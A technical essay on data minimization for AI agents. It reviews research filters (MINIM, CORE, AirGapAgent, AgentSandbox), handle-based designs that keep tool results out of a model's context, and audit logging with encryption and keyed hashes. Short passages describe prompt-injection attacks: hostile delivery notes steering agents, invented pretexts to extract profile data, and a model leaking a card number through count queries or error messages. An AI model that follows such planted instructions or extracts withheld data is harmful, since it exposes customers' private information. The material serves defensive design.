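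Leakage also varied by site. It was 1.9% on Gmail and 0.9% on the shopping site, but 13.5% on Reddit, where personal details appear in ordinary posts. MINIM suppressed more than 99.9% of the codes, passwords and notifications that the researchers had added. Such secrets tend to follow recognisable patterns, which probably makes them easier to catch than a remark about someone's health in a discussion.

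Neither the main experiments nor the appendices test whether an agent can finish a task with the filtered tree. One missing button can end a task. If a task took ten steps, each needing one critical button, and the filter had an independent 99.3% chance of keeping each button, it would keep all ten 93% of the time. The agent might find another route when a button is missing, or it might fail for unrelated reasons. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that work from protected screenshots, has a similar limit. It compares an agent's plans with and without protection on recorded screens, and describes the result as a proxy for task success.

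Yu and colleagues also exclude hostile text and disclosures that accumulate over a long session. The second omission is serious for a filter that works by task, because whatever it releases for one request stays in the agent's context during the next.

### Filtering with completed tasks

A useful test has to measure privacy and task success together. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) explains that a privacy score alone is misleading because a weak agent may fail before it reaches any form that asks for personal data, and so appear to protect privacy. It proposes measuring the share of all tasks that an agent completes while scoring above a chosen privacy threshold. On this measure, a filter that removed the whole screen would score zero because the agent couldn't complete any tasks.

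Fan, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *CORE*, measured both, although separately. Their system splits the work between a small model on the user's side and GPT-4o, a 2024 model, in the cloud. It works as follows:

1. A program divides the phone's screen into at least three blocks, following the layout.
2. The small model reads each block and suggests what the agent might do there, without quoting the elements.
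3. GPT-4o picks the best suggestion or writes a better one.
4. The small model ranks the blocks by their likely use for that step and sends the top one.
5. GPT-4o acts, or asks for the next block if it needs more.

On DroidTask, a set of 143 phone tasks, GPT-4o completed 74.1% when it received every screen in full. With CORE and Gemma 2 9B as the small model, GPT-4o completed 69.2% and received 55.6% fewer screen elements. The number of sensitive elements fell from 969 to 286, by another model's count. Gemma alone, which sends nothing to the cloud, completed 32.9%.

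CORE depends heavily on the follow-up requests. When Fan and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the top-ranked block, success fell to 36.4%, hardly better than Gemma alone. This strongly supports the second half of the minimal-output norm, under which the agent starts with little and can ask for more. It also suggests that a filter like MINIM, which gives the remote model one view and no way to ask for more, might complete fewer tasks than its preservation figures imply.

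On 98 harder tasks from AndroidLab, the same pair of models completed 37.8%, compared with 44.9% for GPT-4o with full screens. The pair sent 35% fewer elements. The number of sensitive elements sent fell by 39% overall, but the number about finance and security fell only from 102 to 90, so a filter can send much less overall and still expose most of the information a thief could use.

The reductions in screen elements may be somewhat overstated, because Fan and colleagues counted only steps at which both systems saw the same screen and made the same decision. CORE also took about one and a half times as long as GPT-4o alone. It doesn't limit how many blocks the cloud model can request, so the model could eventually receive the whole screen. A cap on follow-up requests would limit this, but the agent would complete somewhat fewer tasks.

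### Keeping outsiders away from the filter

Bagdasarian and colleagues designed AirGapAgent in 2024 to address attackers who try to talk the agent into disclosing more, a problem neither MINIM nor CORE was built for. In their scenario, a personal agent holds a user's profile and answers questions from a third party, such as a restaurant taking a booking. The third party can invent a reason for wanting more, for example by claiming that aliens have invaded and will attack the Earth unless they learn the user's age.

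AirGapAgent uses two language models. The first, called the minimiser, receives the user's task and full profile and selects the fields that suit the task. The second talks to the third party and sees only those fields. The minimiser never sees the conversation, so the third party can't change the selection by inventing a pretext. If an honest third party needs another field, the agent asks the user, who can approve that field alone.

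The researchers invented 20 user profiles. One test covered six situations and 20 profile fields for which it was fairly clear what should stay private. A single Gemini Ultra agent that held the whole profile protected 94.4% of the private answers from ordinary questions, but only 45.2% when the questions came with invented reasons. AirGapAgent protected 97.2% and 96.7%. However, it gave 88.7% of the answers that it should have given to ordinary questions, compared with 98.9% for the single agent. With GPT-4 this loss was under one point, although GPT-4 had answered fewer of those questions to begin with. On the full set of eight situations and 26 fields, which included harder cases, invented reasons reduced the single Gemini agent's protection from 88.5% to 33.1%, and AirGapAgent's from 96.8% to 93.2%.

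The minimiser needs a specific description of the task to work well. When Bagdasarian and colleagues gave it only a general area, such as "recommend", instead of a specific request, such as one for a film to watch that night, average protection fell from 96.8% to 68.6%. For the film request, it fell from 95.7% to 50.0%. A filter has the same problem when a user tells the shop's agent only "Sort out my order".

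Gemini Ultra also wrote the labels for what was appropriate to share, which favours its own results. The researchers inspected the labels and found some odd. One marked holiday preferences as suitable to share with a recruiter, on the grounds that an employer might need to plan shifts.

AirGapAgent assumes that the user's data is trustworthy, but much application state isn't. The shop's customers write their own delivery notes, so a minimiser that reads all the stored data also reads anything an attacker has put in those notes. A note might claim that every task requires the full customer list. MINIM's network can't follow instructions as a language model does, but a carefully worded element might still raise its own necessity score. Nobody has published a test of this on MINIM.

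AgentSandbox (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a data minimiser and creates a fresh agent for each task, then discards that agent and its context when the task is done. This removes much of the problem of data outlasting its purpose, which MINIM leaves open. A separate program adjusts the minimiser's instructions by trying different versions and scoring the task results.

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentSandbox on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks with planted hostile instructions. Averaged over four kinds of work, the share of successful attacks fell from 44.4% to 4.3%, while the share of tasks completed without an attack barely changed, from 83.8% to 82.0%. (The paper's text gives 58.84% for attacks on the undefended agent, but this is the average of a neighbouring column, which records tasks completed under attack.)

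These results provide little evidence about minimisation, because the system also has a firewall and a filter on the agent's responses, and the minimiser's instructions deal mostly with which tools to allow. Zhang and colleagues never measured how much personal data the minimiser withheld, and an agent can resist every planted instruction even if it has received the user's whole profile.

### The least a model needs

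All these systems try to predict what a task requires. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2026), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, instead search for the answer by experiment, which gives a standard for judging the predictions. They studied messages that people write to chatbots. For each private detail in a message, the possible actions are to retain it, to abstract it ("New York" becomes "a city in the U.S.") or to redact it. If *x* is the message and *a* a choice of action for every detail, the aim is to

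maximise Priv(*x*, *a*) subject to Util(*x*, *a*) ≥ γ.

Here Priv measures how private the altered message is, Util measures how useful the model's answer to it is after a program restores the real details, and γ is the lowest acceptable usefulness. The researchers set γ so that the answer must be no worse than before.

To find the best choice, a program first hides each detail on its own. If both redacting and abstracting a detail make the answer worse, it has to stay. The program then hides everything else as fully as it can and reveals it a step at a time, trying the more private versions first, until the answer passes. In one example, a user wants an itinerary for a trip to Kerala. The program redacts the name of the state and replaces the departure city with "a major city in South India", but has to keep the travel dates and the name of one destination.

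GPT-5 could handle everyday requests with 85.7% of the private details redacted and another 8.6% abstracted. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, only 19.3% could be redacted. The amount of private detail needed therefore depends on the model as well as the task, and a field list or filter tuned for one model may give another too little or too much. The results also suggest that the large hosted models, which raise the greatest concern about disclosure, need the least private detail.

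The researchers then asked nine models to predict the right action for each detail without any search. The models mostly disclosed more than necessary. They tended to abstract details they could have redacted, even when told that redaction gave more protection. Zhou and colleagues suggest that models may be unable to identify what information they need to solve a task.

The search can't filter such requests live, because the program checks an answer's usefulness by comparing it with the model's answer to the original message, and by then the model has received everything. It is useful as a benchmark and as a source of training examples for a filter that runs on the user's device. The removable share is probably much higher for application state than for these messages, because a person chose to write each detail in a message, whereas a "get state" call returns 2,000 orders that nobody selected.

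### Who should judge what is necessary

The simplest approach is to have the agent's own model do the filtering, but then its provider receives the full observation. Filtering with a second hosted model also sends the full observation to a provider. Bagdasarian and colleagues ran their minimiser on hosted models such as GPT-4, which protects the user from the restaurant but not from the model's provider.

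A small model on the user's device avoids this disclosure but may filter less accurately. It has to predict what a stronger model needs, which Zhou and colleagues found hard even for the strongest models. In CORE, replacing Gemma with Llama 3.1 8B as the small model lowered success on DroidTask from 69.2% to 49.7%, although GPT-4o still made the final decision at every step. Follow-up requests repair many of the small model's mistakes, but they can only add data, so they can't take back an unneeded diagnosis that the provider received in the first block.

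Users know best what they mean to share, and AirGapAgent relies on them for exceptions, but they are less dependable as the main filter. The user study in *Protecting Users From Themselves* (2025) found that even people who cared about privacy revealed sensitive information indirectly. If an agent asked about each of the hundreds of elements on a web page, it would also save users no time, and they would soon approve everything. Users are more likely to think carefully about a question on a single, clearly sensitive item, such as a login code.

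The shop's server is a good place to filter the shop's orders because it already holds them, so filtering there discloses them to nobody new. But the server doesn't know the user's task, so the agent would have to describe it. That description can be private, and an agent under an attacker's influence could give a false one. Filtering on the user's device doesn't solve the problem either, because the shop would first have to send all 2,000 orders to a customer's phone, which would disclose them to that customer.

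Filters also make mistakes that are hard to notice. If a filter hides a warning on the screen, the model has no sign that anything is missing unless the filter leaves a marker. Yu and colleagues also acknowledge that people could misuse such a tool to hide information from oversight.

A fixed policy can limit the damage when a task filter wrongly lets data through. The shop's server can apply its allowed fields, caller checks and budgets before any task filter runs, so the filter can only narrow the view further. For a question like "Has order 1042 shipped?", the filter has almost nothing left to remove. It is most useful for screens and free text, where the developer can't list the fields in advance and a login code may appear whatever the task.

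## Keeping results outside the model's context

For some jobs, the model doesn't need to read any of the data. An agent can export a file, draw a chart or move records between two programs while ordinary code handles the values. The capability saves the full result and gives the model a short summary and a handle. The model passes the handle to a later capability, whose code loads the stored data. This resembles spilling, except that the developer can prevent the model from reading the data back.

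### Exporting the late orders

Suppose one of the shop's staff asks the agent to export all late orders, and 140 of the 2,000 orders are late. Their complete records take up 56,000 characters, or about 14,000 tokens. If the model had to build the file itself, it would read those tokens and then write them out. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (November 2025) gives a similar example of an agent copying the transcript of a two-hour sales meeting into a customer database. The text passes through the model twice, which could add 50,000 tokens, and the model may make mistakes as it copies.

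With a handle, the export works as follows:

1. The model calls a "find late orders" capability.
2. The program runs the query and saves the 140 records in session state, the data it keeps for one conversation. It returns "140 late orders" and the handle "late-7f3a".
3. The model calls "create spreadsheet" with that handle.
4. The program checks that the handle belongs to this staff member, loads the records and writes the file.
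5. The program puts a download link on the staff page and tells the model that the file is ready.

The link should not appear in the tool's result. If the link works without a sign-in and the agent can fetch URLs, the model could download the file and read it.

The handle also doesn't control where the data goes. If the shop's email tool accepted handles and let the model choose the recipient, a hostile message could make the agent send the file to an attacker without reading any orders. The program should therefore set the destination itself. It should also require a separate permission for exports, because the budget of 20 customers a day limits only what the agent looks up, and this file gives the staff member data on 140.

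### Whether the model can open the handle

A handle keeps data from the model only if the model can't open it directly, with a tool that reads stored results, or indirectly, by writing code that prints them. A design that allows either saves context but does not prevent disclosure to the model.

Vectara's *Tool-output offloading* describes how the company's agent platform keeps large results out of the model's context. The model receives an identifier, the size and an outline of the data's structure, and can read the rest with separate tools. Vectara leaves the feature off by default for agents that have none of these tools, so that the model doesn't receive references it can't follow. That default makes sense for saving context, but confidentiality requires references the model can't follow.

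Google's *Advanced tool interception for RMI ADK agents* covers agents that query road-traffic data from Google Maps, where one query can return thousands of rows. The developer adds a callback, a function that runs after the tool finishes and before the model receives the result. The callback saves every row in session state and gives the model only a small sample and the total. The model has no tool for reading the saved rows. It writes its summary from the sample, and the application displays or exports the full table.

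The model can't read the saved rows, but it can query the database again. If the sample were five rows, 28 different queries could return all 140 late orders. One query might be enough, because the callback limits only the number of rows, and SQL can combine many values into a single row. Google designed the callback to reduce cost and delay. The model's ability to retrieve the remaining data hardly matters for road speeds, but it would matter for customer records.

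Google's sample code also saves every result under the same name, so each new result overwrites the last. If the staff member asks for late orders, then for refunds, and then says "export the late ones", an export tool that reads the saved result would produce a file of refunds.

Giving each result its own handle prevents this. TomTom's *Agent Toolkit state* describes a kit for agents that control a map in the browser. The kit numbers its stored datasets ("places-0", "places-1") and passes those identifiers between tools. A search with 15 results gives the model 15 one-line summaries, while the map receives the full data. If the user asks about an old search, the model can call recallState, but that also returns summaries, so these tools alone never give the model the full dataset.

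### Code that runs on hidden data

TomTom's kit also includes tools that run code written by the model. One of them, analyseData, gives the code complete datasets and returns the code's result to the model, according to TomTom's *Code generation*. If the code counts the places near a station, the model receives only a number, but a single line of code could return the whole dataset.

In the browser, TomTom runs this code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no access to the network, browser storage or the rest of the page. The sandbox stops the code from sending data to another site, but it doesn't keep data from the model, because the model is supposed to receive the result.

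The analyseData tool weakens another of TomTom's protections. When developers add their own data to the map, the kit describes it to the model without the text values, because TomTom's *Securing your agent* treats free text as a route for hostile instructions. But analyseData receives the full dataset, so the model's code can return the withheld text. Developers can remove the code tools and keep the others. The processData tool is a partial compromise, since it saves the output of the model's code as a new dataset.

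QDash, open-source software for tracking measurements of quantum chips, also hides data from the model but lets it process that data with code. QDash's *Tool Result Compression* describes how the software replaces a list of records with the field names and the number of rows. The model then writes Python code that receives the full values, and any charts go straight to the user's screen. The summary takes about 1,000 characters, while QDash caps a tool result at 30,000.

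QDash does not document whether text printed by the Python code returns to the model. If it does, the model can print the data behind a handle and read it. Single values also appear unchanged in the summary. If the shop used the same method, a list of 140 orders would be reduced to 20 field names and a count, but a lookup of one order could reach the model almost whole.

Anthropic's code execution design turns an agent's tools into functions that the model's code can call. The results stay in the environment where the code runs, and the model sees only what the code prints or returns. In one example, the code loads a spreadsheet of 10,000 rows, selects the pending orders and prints the count and the first five. Anthropic also reports that loading tool descriptions only when the agent needs them cut token use from 150,000 to 2,000, but that figure doesn't measure how much data stays hidden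 from the model.

The model still controls what is printed, so an agent could print all 10,000 rows. The model also controls the output in Cloudflare's similar tool, which returns the code's result to the model.

Anthropic's remedy for sensitive data is to replace personal details with placeholders. Suppose an agent copies contacts from a spreadsheet into Salesforce, a customer database. The client, which is the program that connects the agent to its tools, turns each email address into a label such as "[EMAIL_1]". If the code prints the rows, the model sees the labels. When the code passes a label to Salesforce, the client looks up the real address and sends that. (Anthropic calls the labels tokens, but they have nothing to do with the units of text that models process.)

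With placeholders, printing the data no longer reveals the details that the client recognises, but a door code in a delivery note could easily get through. Placeholders also limit what the agent's code can do. It apparently handles placeholders too, in which case it could copy an address but couldn't group late orders by town.

An attacker could still misuse a label such as "[EMAIL_1]". If hostile text leads the agent to pass the label to the attacker's own tool, the client may supply the real address. Anthropic suggests fixed rules about where each kind of data can go, which would block this. It also warns that running code written by a model requires a secure sandbox, resource limits and monitoring, which ordinary tool calls don't need.

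### Separate outputs for the model and the application

Several frameworks let a tool return one output for the model and another for the rest of the program. In LangChain's *ToolMessage*, the model receives the "content" and the application keeps the full output as an "artifact". LangChain's *How to return artifacts from a tool* mentions that later tools can use the artifact. For the shop, the content would be "140 late orders" and the handle, and the artifact would be the 140 records.

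Vercel's AI SDK, a kit for building AI applications, can keep a tool's full output in the message history and show it to the user, while a conversion function called toModelOutput determines what the model receives. The function is optional (AI SDK, *Tool Calling*), so a developer has to add it to each tool that needs it.

The conversion can also fail to run. Trigger.dev, a service for running agents and background jobs, warns that the conversion runs only if the SDK has the tool definitions when it converts the messages. The SDK converts saved history again on later turns, so if a program leaves out the definitions then, the full output may enter the context. A test that stops at the first turn would not catch this.

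OpenAI makes a similar separation for apps that run inside ChatGPT, where a tool's result can fill a small interface called a component. According to OpenAI's *Reference*, the model and the component both receive the fields "content" and "structuredContent", but only the component receives "_meta". ChatGPT forwards "_meta" to the component, so the data stays out of the model's context but still passes through software run by the model's provider.

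Each tool also has a setting for who may call it, and by default both the model and the component can. If the shop's component needs a tool that loads stored orders by handle, the developer has to restrict that tool to the component to keep the model from using it. Only the application can then use the handle, because the model may see it but has no tool that accepts it. The documentation for MCP Apps, the open standard behind these interfaces, shows this restriction on a tool that loads stored data in pieces.

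The hidden "_meta" field doesn't always reach the component. In a 2026 forum post, *ChatGPT MCP Apps bridge drops custom _meta from tool results in ui/notifications/tool-result*, a developer reported that ChatGPT had removed it before the component received the result. Another forum post, *MCP Apps*, reported the same fault in Cursor, a code editor, but said that Claude Desktop and VS Code forwarded the field correctly. These are individual reports, and the companies may have fixed the faults since. The fault keeps the data private but leaves the component empty, so a developer in a hurry might move the orders into "structuredContent", where the model reads them.

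| Design | What the model receives | Can the model get the stored values? |
|---|---|---|
| Vectara | Identifier, size and structure | Yes, with reading tools |
| Google | Sample rows and a total | Not from storage, but it can query the source again |
| TomTom, code tools removed | Summaries | Only those in the summaries |
| TomTom, with analyseData | Summaries and the result of its code | Yes, through code |
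| QDash | Field names, row counts, statistics and single values | Undocumented |
| Anthropic, code execution | Whatever the code prints or returns | Yes, through code |
| Anthropic, with placeholders | The same, with labels for recognised personal data | Yes, except recognised personal data |
| LangChain artifact, AI SDK conversion, OpenAI's "_meta" | The part the developer assigns to the model | No, unless another tool returns them |

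### Leaks through summaries, samples and errors

Even when the model can't open the handle, the text that comes with it can disclose data. A sample of five complete orders exposes five customers' details. If the model needs to know what a record looks like, the program can supply an invented one.

Field names can reveal sensitive information. For example, "fraud_score" shows that the shop rates its customers. Some spreadsheets have one column per person, so the column headings are people's names. Statistics can also expose individuals, because the largest refund in a list is one customer's refund.

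A summary may contain the details the developer wanted to hide. TomTom's one-line summaries include names and addresses, which is reasonable for cafés but not for the shop's customers. Making a value less exact sometimes helps. By default, TomTom rounds the user's location to about 100 metres before sending it to the model, according to its *Tool registry*, because a search for nearby places doesn't need a more exact location.

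Counts leak data if the model can choose the filter. Suppose a capability returns only the number of matching orders, but accepts any condition. The model could filter for order 1042 with a card number below a certain value, and a count of 1 or 0 would reveal whether the number is below it. Each query can halve the remaining possibilities, so 54 queries would be enough to find a 16-digit number, since 2<sup>54</sup> is greater than 10<sup>16</sup>. The shop's "find late orders" capability avoids this by accepting no conditions from the model.

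An error message that quotes a record can bypass all of these controls, just as it bypasses Pydantic's cap. TomTom's code tools return error text to the model so that it can correct its code, and the AI SDK also adds tool errors to the conversation. A model that writes the code can also raise an error whose message contains the data, and a program that checks only successful results would let it through. It is safer to give the model a short error code and the row number, and to keep the full message for the developers.

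### What the model can't notice

A model that doesn't read the data can't detect problems in it. Suppose 30 of the 140 late orders are cancelled ones that the query should have excluded. A model reading the rows might well flag the word "cancelled". A model given only a count and a handle reports 140 late orders, and the mistake goes into the file.

A sample solves this only in part and can mislead the model in other ways. If the query sorts orders by courier, the first five may all come from the same one, and the model may wrongly identify that courier as the cause of every delay. Google advises developers to explain in the agent's instructions that tools return samples by design. Without that explanation, the model may needlessly try to explain the missing rows or call the tool again to fetch them. For customer records, those extra calls would also disclose more data.

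The program can do some of the checking. Along with the total, "find late orders" could return the number of cancelled orders, the number with no dispatch date, and the earliest and latest dates. The model could then ask the staff member whether to leave out the 30 cancelled orders. Such checks find only the problems the developer foresaw, so the staff page can also show the first few rows to the staff member, who is allowed to see them and may notice other problems.

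None of these companies reports how often an agent makes mistakes because it can't see the stored data. Hiding the data probably does little harm in an export, where the agent only has to start the job. It does much more harm with a question such as "Why are customers complaining about late orders?", because the answer is in the customers' own words. The model has to read at least some of that text, so a task filter suits the question better than a closed handle.

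Keeping customers' text out of the context improves security, because a hostile delivery note among the 140 orders can't steer an agent that never reads it. But the note is still in the exported file, and if the staff member later asks another agent to summarise the file, that agent will read the note.

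## Recording the full observation while returning a minimal one

When a program passes the model only three values from a 20-field record, its developer also has to decide what the program logs. If it logs only those three values, nobody can check later what it held back. Logging the whole record copies the customer's address and payment reference into the log, which often has more readers than the shop's data store and keeps data for longer.

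### Investigating a wrong reply

Suppose a customer asks when order 1042 left the warehouse. The agent says 5 June, but the parcel left on 2 June. A week earlier, a developer had renamed the "dispatch_date" field to "shipped_on". The order-status policy still listed the old name, so the program dropped the date and the model guessed one.

A log of the returned view contains the order number and the status "shipped", but no date. An investigator can tell from it that the model made up its answer, but not whether the store had a date. A log of the full observation contains "shipped_on: 2 June". An investigator with only this log would probably conclude that the model misread the record, and the shop might rewrite its prompt without fixing the field list. The investigator needs both logs to see that the field list left out the date and that the model made up its answer.

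| Question | From the returned view | From the full observation |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model receive a date? | No | Unknown |
| Did the store hold a date? | Unknown | Yes, 2 June |
| Did the model invent its answer? | Yes | Unknown; it may have misread the record |
| Did the policy remove the date? | Unknown | Unknown without the policy |
| How much did the model's provider receive? | Two values | At most 20 values |

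Neither log shows whether the store's data was correct. If the warehouse entered the wrong date, the investigator would need the courier's records.

When the policy is a fixed list of fields, an investigator can rebuild the returned view by running the old version of the policy on the full observation. This doesn't work if a language model wrote the view as a summary, because a second run may produce different words. In either case, nobody can rebuild the full observation from the view.

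If the shop answers 500 questions a day and keeps each complete record for 180 days, the log will hold 90,000 records, or 36 million characters, which is 45 times the size of the store. It will include addresses that customers have since changed and orders that the shop has deleted. A single "get state" call would add all 2,000 orders.

A developer can avoid some of this by requesting less from the database. If the query names only three fields, the full observation is those three values, and logging it exposes no more than the view does. The renamed field would probably also have caused a database error, which somebody would have noticed sooner than a missing date. But a program that filters a screen or a customer's free text has to read all of it first, so its full observation is unavoidably large.

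### What the audit record should contain

An audit record needs enough detail for an investigator to follow one call from the request to the view. For the question about order 1042, it could look like this:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Call | Identifier, time, capability, argument "1042" and the customer's account number |
| Policy | Order-status policy, version 7 |
| Returned view | The order number and "shipped", exactly as the model received them |
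| Omissions | The names of 18 fields, each with the reason "not on the allowed list", and the original size of 400 characters |
| Link | A random identifier for the full observation, how the program stored it and when it expires |

In this case, an investigator who saw "shipped_on" in the list of omitted fields would have found the outdated policy from that alone, without opening the customer's record. Field names can be sensitive too, so the list belongs in the log, and the model gets only a marker that the program withheld the date.

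Without the original size, an investigator can't tell whether an output cap took effect, which was the problem with the logs in *Harness or Model?*.

For a task filter, the policy version should cover everything that affects the decision, including the user's task, the version of the neural network and its thresholds. In MINIM, the same network removes different elements once an administrator changes the thresholds. Since a screen may have hundreds of elements, the program can group the removed ones by reason and count them. However, if the filter misclassifies a warning as decoration, the log will give that incorrect classification as the reason for removing it.

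The record should include refused calls, since a run of refusals may be the only sign that hostile text was steering the agent. Arguments should be logged with care. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of a widely used standard for recording what programs do, warns that a tool call's arguments may contain sensitive information. For example, if a staff member searches for a customer by name, that name goes into the log even if the search finds nothing.

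OpenTelemetry has one field for a tool's result and no separate field for what a filter removed. Its field for the model's input holds the filtered view returned to the model. Its field for the tool's result could hold the same view if the filter runs inside the tool, or the full observation if the filter runs afterward. A developer who turns on both fields should check what each one contains.

Some systems record an agent's steps without most of the content. Apache's *Agent Runtime Trace* describes a log for agents that run in a test environment. The log always records which agents ran, which models they called, which data they read or wrote, and any errors. It also records whatever the agent prints, unless the developer turns that off. Apache recommends considering turning it off wherever people who shouldn't see everything can read the log, because an agent might print an access key, personal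 details or a login token.

A log without printed output can still leak data. Apache's trace contains the key of each item the agent reads, which in some applications is an email address. It also contains error messages, which may include data from the record that caused the error.

### Five ways to keep the full observation

The link in the audit record can lead to a full, encrypted or redacted copy of the data, or to a copy kept only for a sample of calls. It can also be a fingerprint, a short code computed from the data, with no copy stored.

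| Method | What an investigator can recover | What a thief gets from the log |
|---|---|---|
| Full copy | Everything | Everything |
| Encrypted copy, with the key kept elsewhere | Everything, with the key | Unreadable data |
| Redacted copy | Everything except the masked values | Everything the redactor left in |
| Full copies of one call in 50 | Everything, for 2% of calls | Everything, for the same 2% |
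| Fingerprint only | Nothing, but can test whether a copy is genuine | Very little, if the fingerprint uses a secret key |

Saving a full copy in the ordinary log is the easiest option to build and suits invented test data. For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately and putting only a reference in the log, so that the two can have different access rules. Its documentation lists a common way to write that reference as still to do, so developers have to choose their own.

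Encryption is the best choice when the shop needs complete evidence. The program can encrypt each copy with a public key, while the shop's privacy officer holds the private key that decrypts it. The program can then add copies but can't read old ones, so an attacker who takes over the agent's server can't read past records either. This depends on the officer keeping the private key safe, because a leak would expose every copy and losing the key would make them all unreadable.

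A redacted copy in the log holds fewer secrets but can't be used to check the redactor. If the redactor mistakes a long tracking number for a card number and masks it, the original number is missing from both the log and the model's view.

Sampling works well for faults that recur and badly for individual complaints. If the program keeps a share *p* of calls at random and a fault affects *n* calls, the chance of having at least one example is

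1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If the shop records the full observation for one call in 50, a fault that affects 100 calls has an 87% chance of appearing in the sample, but there is only a 2% chance that the shop kept the full observation for the call behind a customer's complaint about order 1042.

OpenTelemetry recommends that programs run the function for uploading content whether or not the call's trace is in the sample. A developer who keeps traces for 2% of calls could therefore unintentionally store the content of all of them, and most of that content would have no trace pointing to it.

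### Fingerprints and short values

A hash function turns data of any length into a code of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and in practice different data gives a different one. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash. Nobody knows a practical way to run it backwards, which makes a hash look like a safe substitute for the data.

Logging a hash in place of the data isn't safe when the data is short or predictable, because an attacker can guess it. A six-digit login code has only 1,000,000 possible values. An attacker who finds its hash in a log can hash 000000, 000001 and so on until one matches, which takes an ordinary computer about a second. The code may be harmless once it has expired, but the same method works on a date of birth or a phone number. It also works on a longer record if the attacker already knows most of its contents.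 Someone who knows every field of an order except its refund could hash the record once for each plausible amount and look for a match.

Adding a random value (a salt) to the data before hashing it doesn't solve this if the salt is also in the log. The salt stops an attacker from using one precomputed list against every record, but the attacker can still quickly try a million values for each record.

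A keyed hash, such as HMAC, mixes in a secret key *K*:

fingerprint = HMAC(*K*, call identifier + full observation).

An attacker without *K* can't test guesses by computing their fingerprints. The call identifier is included because, without it, two calls that returned the same record would have the same fingerprint, and a reader of the log could see that they matched.

Anyone who holds the key can still guess values, so the people and programs that read the log should not have it. The shop could keep the key in a separate service that reports only whether a submitted copy matches. That service needs to limit attempts, because otherwise someone reading the log could submit a million login codes until one matched.

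ToolRegistry's *Result Size Management* describes a tool library that stores a plain SHA-256 hash with each large result. The hash is used to detect damaged files, and a plain hash is enough for that. Most of the results are also too long to guess. The hash would become a risk if a developer copied it into a permanent log, in place of data meant to stay private, and an attacker could predict most of that data.

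A fingerprint can't restore the original record, with or without a key. If order 1042 has changed from "packed" to "shipped" since the agent read it, the current record gives a different fingerprint. The investigator learns that the record changed, but not what changed. If the store keeps old versions of its records, the investigator can fingerprint each version until one matches. The program has to write out the fields in the same order and format each time, because even an extra space changes the fingerprint.

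The shop could also alter a stored copy and compute a new fingerprint with its own key. To convince an outsider that it hasn't, it can send each fingerprint to an auditor when the call happens.

### Saving before cutting

The program has to save the full observation before anything shortens it. A safe order is:

1. The capability produces the full observation.
2. The program saves it by the chosen method or computes its fingerprint.
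3. The program removes fields that the policy doesn't allow and redacts secrets.
4. It applies the output cap.
5. It writes the audit record, including the returned view and the omissions.
6. It sends the view to the model.

If the shop has chosen a redacted copy, redaction has to come before step 2. Writing the audit record before sending the view means a crash between the two leaves a record of a view the model never received, which is better than a disclosure with no record.

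Everruns, a library for building agents, lets developers add functions, called hooks, that run after each tool. Add-ons can't remove the hook that cuts results to 64 KiB, and it always runs last, so any hook that saves output receives the whole result. If a tool returned the shop's 800,000-character store, a saving hook would get all 2,000 orders and the model would get the first 163. If the cut came first, the saved copy would also have only those 163. When Everruns cuts a result, it logs a warning with the tool's name, the call's identifier, the original size and the limit, even if no hook saved the output.

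Saving a copy of the output as the last step doesn't help if a tool has already shortened that output, as the shell tool in Pydantic's kit does. In an example from Pydantic, that tool returns at most 100,000 characters, and the program saves a copy of any output that reaches 20,000. If a command printed 5 million characters, the "full" copy would contain 2% of them. An audit record should therefore state at which step the program made the copy and whether an earlier step had already cut the data.

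If saving also fails, Pydantic by default truncates the observation and logs a warning, so the agent can continue but the full observation is lost. That is reasonable for an order lookup, as long as the audit record notes the failure. For an export of 140 orders, the program should refuse the call, because otherwise an attacker who could fill the log's disk could take the data without leaving a copy as evidence.

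Sometimes a full copy already exists somewhere the developer hasn't considered. Quarry Systems' *ADR-0014* limits the text output that a helper agent returns to 4 MiB. The company had planned a limit of 1 MiB but found that it cut useful output even in typical runs. The limit applies only to the returned result, so the complete output stays in the logs of the cloud provider that ran the agent. Those logs help with debugging, but different people can read them and they are deleted on a different schedule. A shop that encrypted its audit copies could still have the same orders in plain text there.

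### Stored results that return to the model

When a user returns to a conversation, the program has to rebuild it from storage. If the program stored full observations, rebuilding the conversation can send the model everything the filter withheld the first time.

The agent platform NimbleBrain capped tool results at 50,000 characters, but only while the agent was working, as mgoldsborough (2026) explains in *fix(engine): bound tool results in model context on replay; 1h cache TTL*. It saved the full output and rebuilt the conversation history from the saved version, so the uncapped results went back into the model's context. The developers noticed because a few long conversations accounted for most of their token costs. On 2 June 2026 they merged a fix that also limits results when the history is replayed.

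A rising bill revealed this fault, but the same mistake with a short record would add almost nothing to the bill. In the shop, the model would receive three values about order 1042 on the first turn and all 20 on the next, which would add about 85 tokens. The skipped conversion that Trigger.dev warns about has the same effect.

Leaving old tool results out of the history can make a model deny having tools it has just used, because it sees no evidence of them. A change to Hugging Face's chat software, described on SemanticDiff, restored the results for this reason. The software now replays each stored output up to 8,000 characters. This cap limits token use, but 20 complete orders would fit within it, so it is not enough to protect the shop's customers.

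The safest fix is to store the returned view separately and rebuild the conversation only from that. The model then sees only what its earlier calls originally returned to it. The audit copies should be kept in storage that none of the agent's tools can open. ToolRegistry's stored results don't meet this condition, because the library gives the model an identifier and a tool for reading the full text.

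To check whether the program replays withheld data to the model, a developer can put an invented phrase in a withheld field, ask the agent about that record, and then close and reopen the conversation. The phrase should not appear in any request to the model. The test also has to cover summaries of old results. For example, MemberIntel, a small project that stores every tool result, adds a dated "Previously fetched" block to later turns. A block like this could contain withheld values if the program wrote it from the full observation.

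### How long the copies last and who can read them

Default settings vary from keeping nothing to keeping everything indefinitely.

| System | What it stores by default | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry conventions | No messages or tool results | Not applicable |
| Apache trace | Up to 2,000 events of 4 KB each | One request; the server keeps nothing |
| ToolRegistry | Nothing; if the developer turns storage on, every truncated result | 24 hours, or less if the store exceeds 64 MiB |
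| MemberIntel | Every tool result | 180 days, with 200 rows per conversation |
| Pydantic, workspace storage | Spilled results | As long as the workspace exists |
| Pydantic, local file storage | Spilled results | Forever, unless the developer sets a limit |

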